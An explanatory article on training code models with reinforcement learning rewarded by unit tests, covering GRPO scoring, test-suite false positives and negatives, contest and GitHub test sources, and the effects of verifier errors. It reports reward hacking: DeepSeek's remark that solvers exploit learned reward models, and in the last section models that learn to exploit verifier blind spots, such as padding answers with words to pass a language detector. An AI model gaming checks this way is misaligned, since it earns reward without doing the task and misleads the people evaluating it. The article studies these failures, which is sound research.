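# Human-written and model-written tests as rewards for training AI

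## How a test becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program marks each attempt pass or fail, and the training procedure makes attempts like the passing ones more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the model's code and check the output. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls learning from unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) a standard recipe for improving language models at programming.

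People write the checks, or a stronger model does, usually relying on solutions, specifications or training data that people produced. This dependence raises the questions of whether human test-writing limits how far the method can go and what could evaluate a model once no stronger model exists.

### A small programming problem

Suppose the task is to write a program that reads a whole number w between 1 and 100 and prints YES if w is the sum of two positive even numbers, and NO otherwise. The right output is YES for 8, which is 2 + 6, and NO for 5. It is also NO for 2, which is easy to miss because 2 is even, but 2 + 0 doesn't count because 0 isn't positive. A correct program therefore prints YES when w is even and greater than 2.

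This is a verifiable task, meaning a program can check the result. A test case is an input together with the output that a correct solution must produce, such as 8 with YES. The test suite is all the test cases that decide whether a solution earns the reward. A verifier is any program that returns pass or fail for an attempt, and a test suite is one kind of verifier. The solver is the model in training, and the test writer is the person or model that produces the tests. The oracle is whatever supplies the expected output for a test input, usually a reference solution, which is a program that people already accept as correct.

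The usual reward is all or nothing:

R(C, T) = 1 if Exec(C, I) = O for every test case (I, O) in T, and 0 otherwise.

Here C is the solver's program, T is the test suite, and Exec(C, I) is the output of C on input I. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as the standard reward for code and point out that it assumes an ideal suite. They say a useful suite should be sound, so that the reference solution passes, and discriminative, so that plausible wrong programs fail. A suite with only the inputs 8 and 5 is sound, but it accepts a program that prints YES for every even number. Adding the input 2 catches that program. With only 100 possible inputs, a test writer could test all of them, but most tasks allow far too many inputs for that, so the writer has to choose.

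Before the formula can return anything, someone must supply four things:

- The task statement. If it leaves out the word "positive", then 2 = 0 + 2 becomes a defensible YES, and no test can settle what the solver should have done.
- The test inputs. Leaving out 2 lets a wrong program through.
- The expected outputs. If the oracle itself contains the even-number mistake, the suite demands YES for 2. Every correct solution then fails and the mistaken one passes.
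- The rule for comparing outputs, which the formula hides in its equals sign. Does a trailing space matter? If the task asked for the two numbers themselves, 8 would have several right answers, and a comparison with one stored answer would reject the others. The test case then needs a condition (both numbers positive and even, with sum w) in place of a fixed output.

These four things often come from different sources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes gathering 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming-contest sites whose original tests were not public. The sites supplied the problem statements, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used people's correct submissions to discard invalid test cases, and their incorrect submissions to select cases that expose faults.

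An alternative to all-or-nothing scoring is to reward the share of test cases that a program passes. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards across three base models, training each for 768 steps. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the chance that a single attempt passes every test was 40.9% with the share-based reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. The chance that at least one of sixteen attempts passes every test was 55.6% with the share-based reward and 57.6% with the other. With another model, the share-based reward did worse on both measures. Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. In the small problem above, the even-number program scores 0.99 over all 100 inputs, although it misses the one point that makes the task interesting. A program with perfect logic that misspells YES scores 0.51, the same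 as a program that always prints NO.

### From verdicts to learning

A verdict of 1 or 0 does nothing until a training algorithm turns it into a change in the model. A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The solver makes a group of attempts at the same task, and GRPO scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

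score = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The score is called the advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of the text in an attempt if its score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative, in proportion to the score's size. It also caps how far one update can move the model, and usually penalizes drifting from an earlier version.

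If three of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passing attempt scores (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failing attempt scores (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77, so the eight scores sum to zero. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general result that when a share p of attempts pass, each pass scores √((1 − p)/p) and each failure scores −√(p/(1 − p)). Some implementations, as in *SPPO* (2026), use the sample standard deviation instead, which harmlessly changes the scores for this group to +1.21 and −0.72.

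| Attempts accepted, out of 8 | Score of each accepted attempt | Score of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the solver learns nothing from the tests on that task. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) starts from this practical problem, where eight attempts at a hard question all fail and produce no update, while an easy question gets more attempts than it needs.

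If the test suite mistakenly accepts one wrong program along with the three correct ones, four of the eight attempts pass. The wrong program's score rises from −0.77 to +1.00, and the correct programs' scores fall from +1.29 to +1.00, so training reinforces the wrong program as strongly as each correct one. If the suite instead rejects one of the three correct programs, that program's score falls from +1.29 to −0.58, and training pushes the solver away from a solution that works. The scores of the two correct programs that still pass rise to +1.73, which partly offsets the harm.

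A test suite's mistakes matter most on hard tasks. If all eight attempts are wrong and the suite accepts one, that attempt scores +2.65, the highest score possible in a group of eight. An accurate suite would have produced no update. If only one attempt is correct and the suite rejects it, the group produces no update, and the model doesn't learn from the correct attempt.

### Counting the mistakes

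A false positive is a wrong solution that the tests accept. A false negative is a correct solution that the tests reject. Real suites make both kinds of mistake, at rates that differ from one collection of tasks to another, so it helps to fix the measures on invented counts first. Suppose a solver makes 100 attempts, 40 of them correct:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
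| Correct solutions | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong solutions | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The tests produce 12 false positives and 4 false negatives. The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the tests accept, which is 36/40, or 90%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that the tests reject, which is 48/60, or 80%. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is 36/48, or 75%.

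Precision depends on the solver as well as on the tests. If only 10 of 100 attempts at a harder task are correct, and the same suite still accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, it accepts 9 correct programs and 18 wrong ones. Precision falls to 33%, so two-thirds of the programs that training rewards are wrong. A precision figure therefore means little without the success rate of the solver that produced the attempts.

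For GRPO, the gap between how often correct and wrong programs earn the reward matters most. In the table, a correct program earns it 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, a gap of 0.70, where perfect tests would give 1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, multiplies the training signal by this gap (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) to account for errors. At a gap of zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness. The calculation assumes that mistakes are random, with every wrong program equally likely to pass, but mistakes in a test suite are often systematic. A suite without the input 2 accepts the even-number program every time, and a solver that finds this program earns no more reward by switching to a correct one.

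All of these measures need a ground truth, a verdict that counts as correct when others are judged against it. Experimenters can get one by adding the errors themselves. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems with unit tests, treats one checker's verdicts as the truth, and adds errors to them to produce the reward. Outside such experiments, the truth is harder to establish. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a common case in which a program that fails any of a contest problem's public tests is wrong, but one that passes them all may still fail the hidden tests.

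### Other sources of reward

Tests are easy to confuse with three other ways of judging a model's output. Human preference ratings record which of two responses a person likes better. They suit requests with no single right result, such as a letter or advice, and don't establish that the preferred response is correct. A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts a judgement, often a preference rating, and can score any response without running it. An answer key stores the final answer to a question, which a program compares with the solver's answer.

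DeepSeek used several of these in one model. For general requests, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using another of its models in place of human raters. For mathematics, code and logic, it used fixed rules instead of neural reward models. The company said it had seen such models fail through reward hacking, in which the solver gets the reward by exploiting the check without doing the intended task. Even for general requests, DeepSeek used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked the same problem.

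That is a reasonable argument for tests, but the evidence is mixed. Seven months earlier, in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), the same company had made the opposite choice. Some of its problems had few test cases, which made the raw pass-or-fail verdicts noisy, so it trained a reward model on those verdicts and used the model's scores instead. On its in-house LeetCode problems, this clearly worked better than using the raw verdicts. More recently, *CodeScaler* (2026) reported that its learned reward model for code consistently outperformed rewards from running tests. The 2024 result suggests that the choice depends partly on how good the available tests are. A learned model can compensate for having too few tests, but the solver can exploit the model's errors.

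Answer keys are the kind of reward most similar to tests. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions each came with a reference answer, and a response earned 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't. Such a question needs a statement, an answer and a comparison rule, but no test inputs. Xu, Chen and colleagues explain that this method doesn't work for code, because two programs that do the same thing may look completely different, so a verifier has to compare their behaviour. An answer key also checks only the final answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Its 22,000 multiple-choice science questions had between four and eight options each, so a blind guess would earn the full reward at least one time in eight. According to *Checking the Checkers*, whether a right answer reached by luck or bad reasoning counts as a false positive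 depends on whether the reward is meant to track the answer or the reasoning.

### History

Researchers used unit tests as rewards before the method had its current name. *CodeRL* (2022) gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. The training algorithm GRPO followed in February 2024, at first with scores from a learned reward model. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (November 2024), which replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct response and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* applied this to roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and in following checkable instructions, and left rewards based on running code to later work. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with rule-based rewards on a large scale. An experimental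 version, which skipped the usual first stage of imitating worked examples, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. For code, DeepSeek trained on 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes from GitHub. The bug fixes came with unit tests that the repaired code had to pass.

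## Tests that people wrote for other purposes

People wrote the contest problems and bug fixes in DeepSeek-R1's training data for purposes other than training a model. The contest tests were for ranking contestants, and the tests in software projects were for keeping old bugs from coming back. Short programming exercises also come with tests, usually a few examples that show what a function should do. Some companies now pay experts to write tests for training, but the open collections still draw heavily on this older material. A test suite can work well for its original purpose and still make a poor reward, because a reward should accept every correct solution, including ones the test writer never imagined, and reject every wrong one.

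### Programming contests

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual format of a programming contest. Contestants get five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem statement includes a few example tests, usually one to four, according to *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026). When a contestant submits a program, a server runs it on a larger set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all, but not always why it failed. Wrong submissions incur a penalty. Hiding the tests stops contestants from earning points with a program that just prints stored answers.

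When a problem has more than one right answer, the problem setter has to write a checker, a small program that tests whether the output meets the problem's conditions. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from Codeforces. The input is two whole numbers, l and r, and the program must print two different whole numbers x and y, both between l and r, such that y is a multiple of x. For l = 3 and r = 10, "3 6", "3 9", "4 8" and "5 10" are all right. About a quarter of the problems in the paper's collection need a checker.

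The statement of this problem also guarantees that an answer exists, so the setter must make sure that every test has one. The smallest multiple of x, apart from x itself, is 2x, so there is an answer only if 2l is at most r. With l = 6 and r = 10 there is no answer, and a correct program might crash or print anything. Setters typically enforce such guarantees with a validator, a program that checks each input against the statement. People who assemble tests afterwards can include inputs that violate them. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that incorrect test cases were one of the main causes of inaccurate verdicts in CodeContests, the dataset that Li, Choi and colleagues released with their model.

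### Why worst-case inputs matter

Contest problems set a time limit, often a couple of seconds, to separate efficient solutions from ones that are correct but inefficient. The limit only works if some test input makes the inefficient solutions too slow, and random inputs often fail to do this.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a tree, a structure in which every node except the root hangs from one parent by an edge, and each edge has a length. The task is to add up every node's distance to the root. Suppose A hangs from the root, B from A and C from B, by edges of length 5, 2 and 4. Their distances to the root are 5, 7 and 11, so the answer is 23.

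A slow program walks from each node up to the root, adding the edge lengths. It crosses one edge for A, two for B and three for C, which makes six steps. A fast program starts at the root and adds each edge length to the distance it has already found for the parent: 5, then 5 + 2 = 7, then 7 + 4 = 11. That takes three steps. Both programs print the total, 23, and are right on every tree.

With three nodes the difference hardly matters. In general, the slow program's work is the number of nodes times their average depth, where a node's depth is the number of edges between it and the root. If a test writer generates a tree by attaching each new node to a randomly chosen earlier one, the average depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Attaching each node to the one before it instead produces a chain, whose average depth is about half the number of nodes.

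| Tree with 100,000 nodes | Average depth | Steps, slow program | Steps, fast program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 11 | about 1.1 million | about 100,000 |
| Chain | about 50,000 | about 5 billion | about 100,000 |

On a machine that runs 300 million steps a second, the slow program takes about 4 milliseconds on the random tree and about 17 seconds on the chain. It would pass a suite of a thousand large random trees but fail on a single chain.

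The setter had to imagine the slow program before writing the chain. Another of He and colleagues' examples shows how specific a test input may need to be. The task is to delete pairs of equal neighbouring letters from a string until none remain, and the slow program scans the whole string again after each round of deletions. A random string needs few scans because it contains few such pairs, and a string like "aabbcc" loses all its pairs in the first scan. A mirrored string like "abccba" makes the program slow because each deletion exposes the next pair. At 100,000 letters, a mirrored string forces about 50,000 scans.

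Slow programs seem to be a bigger problem in training than in contests. In He and colleagues' samples, 14.9% of incorrect human-written programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 30.0% of incorrect programs from three language models. The comparison is rough because the two samples covered different sets of problems. But it suggests that a test suite good enough for human contestants may not be good enough for models, which make a different mix of mistakes.

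Of the three sources, contests provide the tests closest to what training needs. The setter wants to accept all correct programs and reject wrong ones, and the problem statement defines which outputs are correct. However, accepting a wrong program in a contest ranks one contestant too high, whereas in training it makes the solver more likely to write similar programs.

### Access to the hidden tests

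For most problems, the human-written tests are proprietary and impossible to collect from the web, according to He and colleagues. Codeforces shows tests on its results pages after a contest ends, but Li, Choi and colleagues note that it cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters. The tests that people can copy in full are therefore mostly small. The large tests that catch slow programs are missing, because an input such as a chain of 100,000 nodes takes hundreds of thousands of characters to write down.

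AtCoder used to publish its tests on Dropbox for users to review and study. AtCoder's *Suspension of Test Case Publication*, an undated notice, says the company stopped because some users had used the tests in ways it hadn't anticipated, such as copying its judging system elsewhere. The notice calls the suspension temporary, but He and colleagues had to rely on a partial archive saved on GitHub. More recently, AtCoder announced that from August 2026, to keep its contests free, it would license users' submitted programs to AI companies unless the users opt out. This gives the companies a supply of solutions, but the announcement doesn't cover test cases.

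One exception is open-r1, a project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 in the open, which distributes problems from the 2020 to 2024 International Olympiads in Informatics, with test cases and the organisers' solutions. But one olympiad sets only a few problems a year.

He and colleagues submitted the solver's programs to the contest site itself, on a small scale, to find out which were correct. They say this is far too slow to replace tests as a source of rewards during training.

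There are plenty of contest problems and solutions, but too few tests. *CodeContests+* says this shortage prevents people from turning public problems into training tasks. *PaCoRe* (2026) describes gathering about 29,000 problems from contest sources and about 14,000 more from recent open datasets, then having language models write additional tests because the open datasets had too few. He and colleagues also had a model write tests, and used people's accepted solutions to get the expected outputs.

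### From a bug report to a task

The second source is software repositories. A repository stores a project's code and a record of every change to it. On GitHub, users report bugs or ask for features in issues. A programmer responds with a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. Programmers often include tests in the same pull request to show that the bug is gone. They keep these tests in the repository mainly to guard against regressions, in which a later change brings the bug back.

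Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the pull request, and has to produce a patch, meaning a set of edits. To find suitable tasks, they took these steps:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories.
2. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files.
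3. They added the pull request's tests to the old code, ran them, then added the rest of the pull request and ran them again.
4. They kept the task if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second, and if the code installed and ran without errors.

This left 2,294 tasks. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and passes once the merged fix is in place, and is meant to show that a patch does what the issue asked. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the fix, and checks that a patch doesn't break anything that used to work. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, or a fix that breaks something else, therefore counts the same as no fix.

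Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 tests per task that guard existing behaviour, but only 40% of the tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test. In the other 60%, only one test checks whether the patch has solved the problem. This imbalance makes sense given the tests' original purpose, since a project accumulates regression tests over years, while a programmer fixing one bug may add only one.

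SWE-bench was a benchmark, for measuring models. Its creators also collected 19,000 tasks for training, but these taught a model to imitate the merged fixes, so they didn't need tests. Reinforcement learning does need them, and later collections have applied the same filter to far more pull requests. The largest effort here is by Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, at the cloud company Nebius:

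| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 29,511,758 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| From repositories worth the cost of setting up | 583,809 |
| Code runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
| Three language models judge the issue clear enough | 33,049 |
| Same results in three repeated runs | 32,079 |

About one pull request in 920 passed every filter. Many had no tests or no linked issue. Trying to run the code eliminated 93% of the candidates that reached that step, the largest share of any step, since an old version of a project may need particular versions of dozens of other programs. Badertdinov and colleagues gave a language model one attempt per repository to work out how to install it, and it succeeded for about a fifth of them. The last filter removed nearly a thousand tasks with flaky tests, which pass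 on one run and fail on the next although the code hasn't changed.

In a smaller search, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, also discarded most of what they found. They ran 102,582 pairs of code versions, before and after a merged change, and kept the 2,308 (about one in 44) in which the test results improved and nothing got worse. Contests lack tests, but people have written millions of pull requests with tests for repositories. The difficulty with repositories is getting old code to run and finding a clear statement of the task.

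To get around the missing issues, Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks for which a language model wrote the statement from the pull request's description and code changes. These statements may reveal the fix, because the code changes given to the model contain it. Another model checked 509 of the statements and flagged 23% for revealing implementation details that were not in the reference statement, and 2.4% for revealing the solution outright.

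### What the admission check proves

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes using pull requests in the same way and describes their test cases as providing "objective correctness signals". Running a test gives an objective result, but that result may not show whether the code is correct, and the check used to admit tasks to a collection can't determine whether it does.

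The check runs the tests on two programs. The original code must fail and the merged fix must pass. Training relies on a much stronger condition, that for every patch the solver might write, the all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it isn't. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the point in terms of attainability. The check shows that a patch can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch will or that only correct patches will.

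Suppose someone reports in an issue that a function for reading dates crashes on empty text, and asks for an error message instead. The merged fix gives the message "No date given", and the new test checks for those exact words.

| Program | Correct? | Tests | Run in the admission check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, which crashes | No | Fail | Yes |
| Merged fix, "No date given" | Yes | Pass | Yes |
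| Another fix, "The date is empty" | Yes | Fail | No |
| A patch that gives "No date given" for empty text and also for valid short dates such as "1 May 24" | No | Pass, if no test uses a short date | No |

The task passes the admission check, but the tests give the wrong result for both programs that the check didn't run. The third row is a false negative and the fourth is a false positive.

A test that demands the project's own wording is reasonable for that project, because other programs may depend on the wording and the maintainers want to know if someone changes it by accident. Zhang and colleagues describe such a test as a fair regression test but a wrong reward label, because the solver has no way of knowing the wording. They then audited SWE-Gym, a widely used training collection, and found many tasks whose tests reject correct fixes.

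Tests can fail before a fix without showing anything about the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes "error2pass" tasks, in which the tests couldn't run at all on the original code, for example because they call a function that only the merged fix created. The tests "fail" beforehand and pass afterwards, so the task qualifies. But a correct fix that gives the new function a different name fails in the same way. *SWE-Factory* argues that benchmarks should exclude such tasks because they make models look worse than they are. Using their tests as a reward would push the solver towards guessing names.

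Some developers now do more than the basic check. Badertdinov and colleagues attach to each task a list of the functions and classes that its tests call, which deals with the naming problem when the list is complete. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewriting faulty task descriptions where possible, dropping tasks whose defects remained, and having agents inspect repositories, trace how the tests pass or fail a solution, and run candidate solutions. The basic check tries only two programs, so running more candidates addresses its weakness directly, though it still can't cover every patch that a solver might write.

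### Short exercises

The third source is small sets of exercises, each with a sentence or two describing a function and a few tests illustrating it. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, has about three tests per task. Li, Choi and colleagues count an average of 7.77 tests per problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions, and 20.99 in APPS, which includes harder problems.

Three examples are often enough for a human reader, who also has the description, but they are much less useful as a verifier. Suppose the exercise is to return the larger of two numbers, and the tests pair (3, 5) with 5, (2, 9) with 9, and (1, 4) with 4. A function that always returns the second number passes all three. A reader would know from the description that this function is wrong, but the tests compare only outputs.

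Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help. The function that returns the second number would pass a hundred tests if the larger number came second in all of them. Li, Choi and colleagues warn that a high average number of tests doesn't guarantee thoroughness, since some problems may have far fewer and some tests may check similar cases. For the problems they used to evaluate their own model, they required at least five tests beyond the examples, with at least two different outputs among them, so that a program that always prints YES couldn't pass. This is a sensible minimum, but the function that returns the second number could still pass tests that meet it.

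### Sizes of the collections

Contest collections now contain tens of thousands of problems, and the largest repository collection is about the same size. The figures below are counts of tasks available for training.

| Collection | Tasks | Where the tests come from | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 13,328 | People, about 17 per problem, plus about 79 made by altering existing inputs | Li, Choi and colleagues |
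| CodeContests+ | 11,636 | Language models, about 100 per problem | *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) |
| HardTests | about 26,600 | A language model, with outputs from people's solutions | He and colleagues |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Pull requests | Zhang and colleagues |
| R2E-Gym, part without SWE-bench's repositories | 4,578 | Repositories, or generated | *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) |
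| SWE-Next | 2,308 | Pull requests | Liang and colleagues |
| SWE-rebench V2, main set | 32,079 | Pull requests | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| SWE-rebench V2, additional set | over 120,000 | Pull requests, with statements by a language model | Badertdinov and colleagues |

HardTests began with 47,136 problems. About 14,600 dropped out because they lacked an accepted solution or didn't use standard input and output, and the model failed to produce usable tests for about 5,900 more. CodeContests+ has plenty of tests per problem, but *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* describes them as so similar that they limit what a solver can learn.

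Published training runs often use far fewer tasks than the total available. *When Every Rollout Fails* drew on about 7,000 tasks from SWE-Gym and the R2E-Gym subset, but left out 31 because the files needed to run them were no longer available. In the contest collections, models already write many of the tests because the problem setters' own tests are unavailable. Most tests in the repository collections are still those that programmers wrote for their own projects.

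## Wrong solutions that pass the tests

A test suite covers only some of the possible inputs, so it accepts any program that gives the right outputs on those, even if the program fails on others. If a program fails on one valid input in 10,000, a hundred random tests will miss the fault 99% of the time.

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that passed all of a contest benchmark's tests for a problem but gave different answers on another input. The problem starts with a list of numbers. Each move removes two neighbouring numbers and scores the difference between them, and the numbers on either side of the gap become neighbours. The moves continue until at most one number remains, and the program must print the highest possible total. On the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one program printed 159 and the other printed 167.

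The highest possible total is 159, reached by removing 98 and 77 for 21 points, then 86 and 25 for 61, then 2 and 79, which are now neighbours, for 77. A total of 167 is impossible because one of the seven numbers must remain at the end, and numbers on opposite sides of it can never become neighbours. Each side must therefore have an even number of entries, so the remaining number is the first, third, fifth or seventh in the list. The best totals in those four cases are 157, 99, 122 and 159. Ma and colleagues trace the mistake to a shortcut that doesn't fully enforce the rule about neighbours. The shortcut happened to give the right output on every input in the suite.

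They found the revealing input with a model they trained to search for inputs on which two programs disagree. Random inputs are much less useful for this. When Ma and colleagues used test inputs to choose the best of 64 programs for each USA Computing Olympiad problem, 16 of the benchmark's own inputs worked better than 64 random ones.

Gaps like this are common in repository tasks too. *Checking the Checkers* summarises an audit by Rajan (2026), in which an automated attacker searched for wrong patches that pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked, and for at least 25% of the tasks in R2E-Gym. These figures measure how many tasks have a gap that a deliberate search can find, not how often a solver in training would earn a reward for wrong code.

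In their 2022 work on AlphaCode, Li, Choi and colleagues found that 62% of the programs accepted by the available contest tests were wrong. The figure fell to 4% after they created more tests by altering existing inputs and removed evaluation problems that still had too few tests. They called this the false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, so precision rose from 38% to 96%. The improvement applies to the problems they used for evaluation, and the 4% does not count programs that gave correct outputs but ran too slowly.

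### Random errors

If a suite's mistakes are random, a correct attempt's expected reward is the true positive rate. A wrong attempt's expected reward is the false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept. The gap between them is

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

If a share s of a group's attempts is correct, the group's expected average reward is

s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × false positive rate = false positive rate + sJ.

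A correct attempt therefore beats the average by (1 − s)J, and a wrong attempt falls short of it by sJ. With perfect tests J is 1, so test errors multiply both amounts by J.

Suppose a quarter of the attempts are correct, and the tests accept 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. The table gives expected values for a large group.

| | Perfect tests | Tests with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of a correct attempt | 1.00 | 0.90 |
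| Reward of a wrong attempt | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Correct attempt, relative to the average | +0.75 | +0.525 |
| Wrong attempt, relative to the average | −0.25 | −0.175 |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.433 | 0.484 |
| Score of a correct attempt | +1.73 | +1.08 |
| Score of a wrong attempt | −0.58 | −0.36 |

Both differences from the average shrink to 70% of their original size, because J is 0.70. GRPO then divides by a slightly larger standard deviation, so the gap between the scores is about 63% of what it would be with perfect tests. The solver still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

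*Rate or Fate?* extends this to a whole training run. In its simplest version, with one kind of correct solution and one kind of wrong one, the share p of wrong attempts at a task changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, p has no systematic tendency to change, and if J is negative, p rises until nearly every attempt is wrong. The paper concludes that random errors affect the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome, as long as J stays positive. At J = 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps.

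This conclusion holds only if the solver already solves the task occasionally, because the formula gives no change at p = 1. Training must also leave out the usual penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. With that penalty, p settles at a level that depends on J, so errors also reduce the final accuracy.

The paper's experiment on Python problems ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. Before training, the solver got about 12.8% of the validation problems right on its first attempt.

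| Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | J | Solved on the first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. However, every solver with faulty tests was still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that one eventually catches up.

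At J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. This may be because accepting wrong programs makes rewards vary more early in training, when most attempts are wrong. For a solver that is right 13% of the time, σ is more than twice as large with a suite that accepts 70% of wrong programs as with one that rejects 70% of correct programs, and a larger σ slows learning. The formula predicts that rejecting correct programs does more harm once most attempts are correct, but these solvers never reached that point.

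Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error in test results an 8-billion-parameter model tolerates during training. They trained it on 374 MBPP exercises and, for each group of attempts, inverted all the test results with a fixed probability. With accurate results, the model's average reward on the validation exercises was 0.890. The average stayed within one percentage point of that when they inverted up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

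Inverting a whole group is a fairly mild error because it only reverses the sign of every score. If this happens to 30% of groups, the average signal still points in the right direction, at 40% of its normal strength (70% minus 30%). Plesner and colleagues also tried inverting the results of 10% of individual attempts. The best validation reward fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they inverted 10% of whole groups. They made only two runs with individual errors, but the comparison suggests that the damage doesn't depend on the error rate alone.

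In both papers' experiments, the errors are new each time the solver attempts a task. A wrong program that earns the reward by luck often fails the next time, so these rewards tend to average out over many attempts. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that these controlled experiments don't model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

### Errors that repeat

A real suite's mistakes repeat, as with the even-number program. Suppose a suite again accepts 90% of correct programs at random and 20% of wrong ones, but the accepted wrong ones are all copies of one program. That program always earns 1, while a correct program earns 0.9 on average. J over all attempts is still 0.70 before training, so measuring it then would not reveal that the solver gains most by writing the wrong program. As the solver writes it more often, the false positive rate rises from 20% towards 100%, and J falls towards −0.10.

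*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference in a controlled setting. It defines random errors as ones that depend only on whether an attempt is correct, and systematic errors as ones that also depend on the question and the content of the attempt. A solver can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

The researchers trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The answers are easy to calculate, so the researchers could build mistakes into a verifier and still track how often the models were actually right. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for up to 500 steps without repeating a question. With an accurate verifier, the models' success rates rose from about 20% to about 90%.

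| Mistake added to the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at 20% or 50% | Delay, with a similar final result in most cases |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Delay while the solver learns to avoid the format |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau below the normal result |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
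| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

The systematic false negatives did surprisingly little lasting damage. When the verifier rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive words that got its answers past the language detector. Both could then earn rewards by solving the problems. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the model has no way around the error and can't learn anything from those questions.

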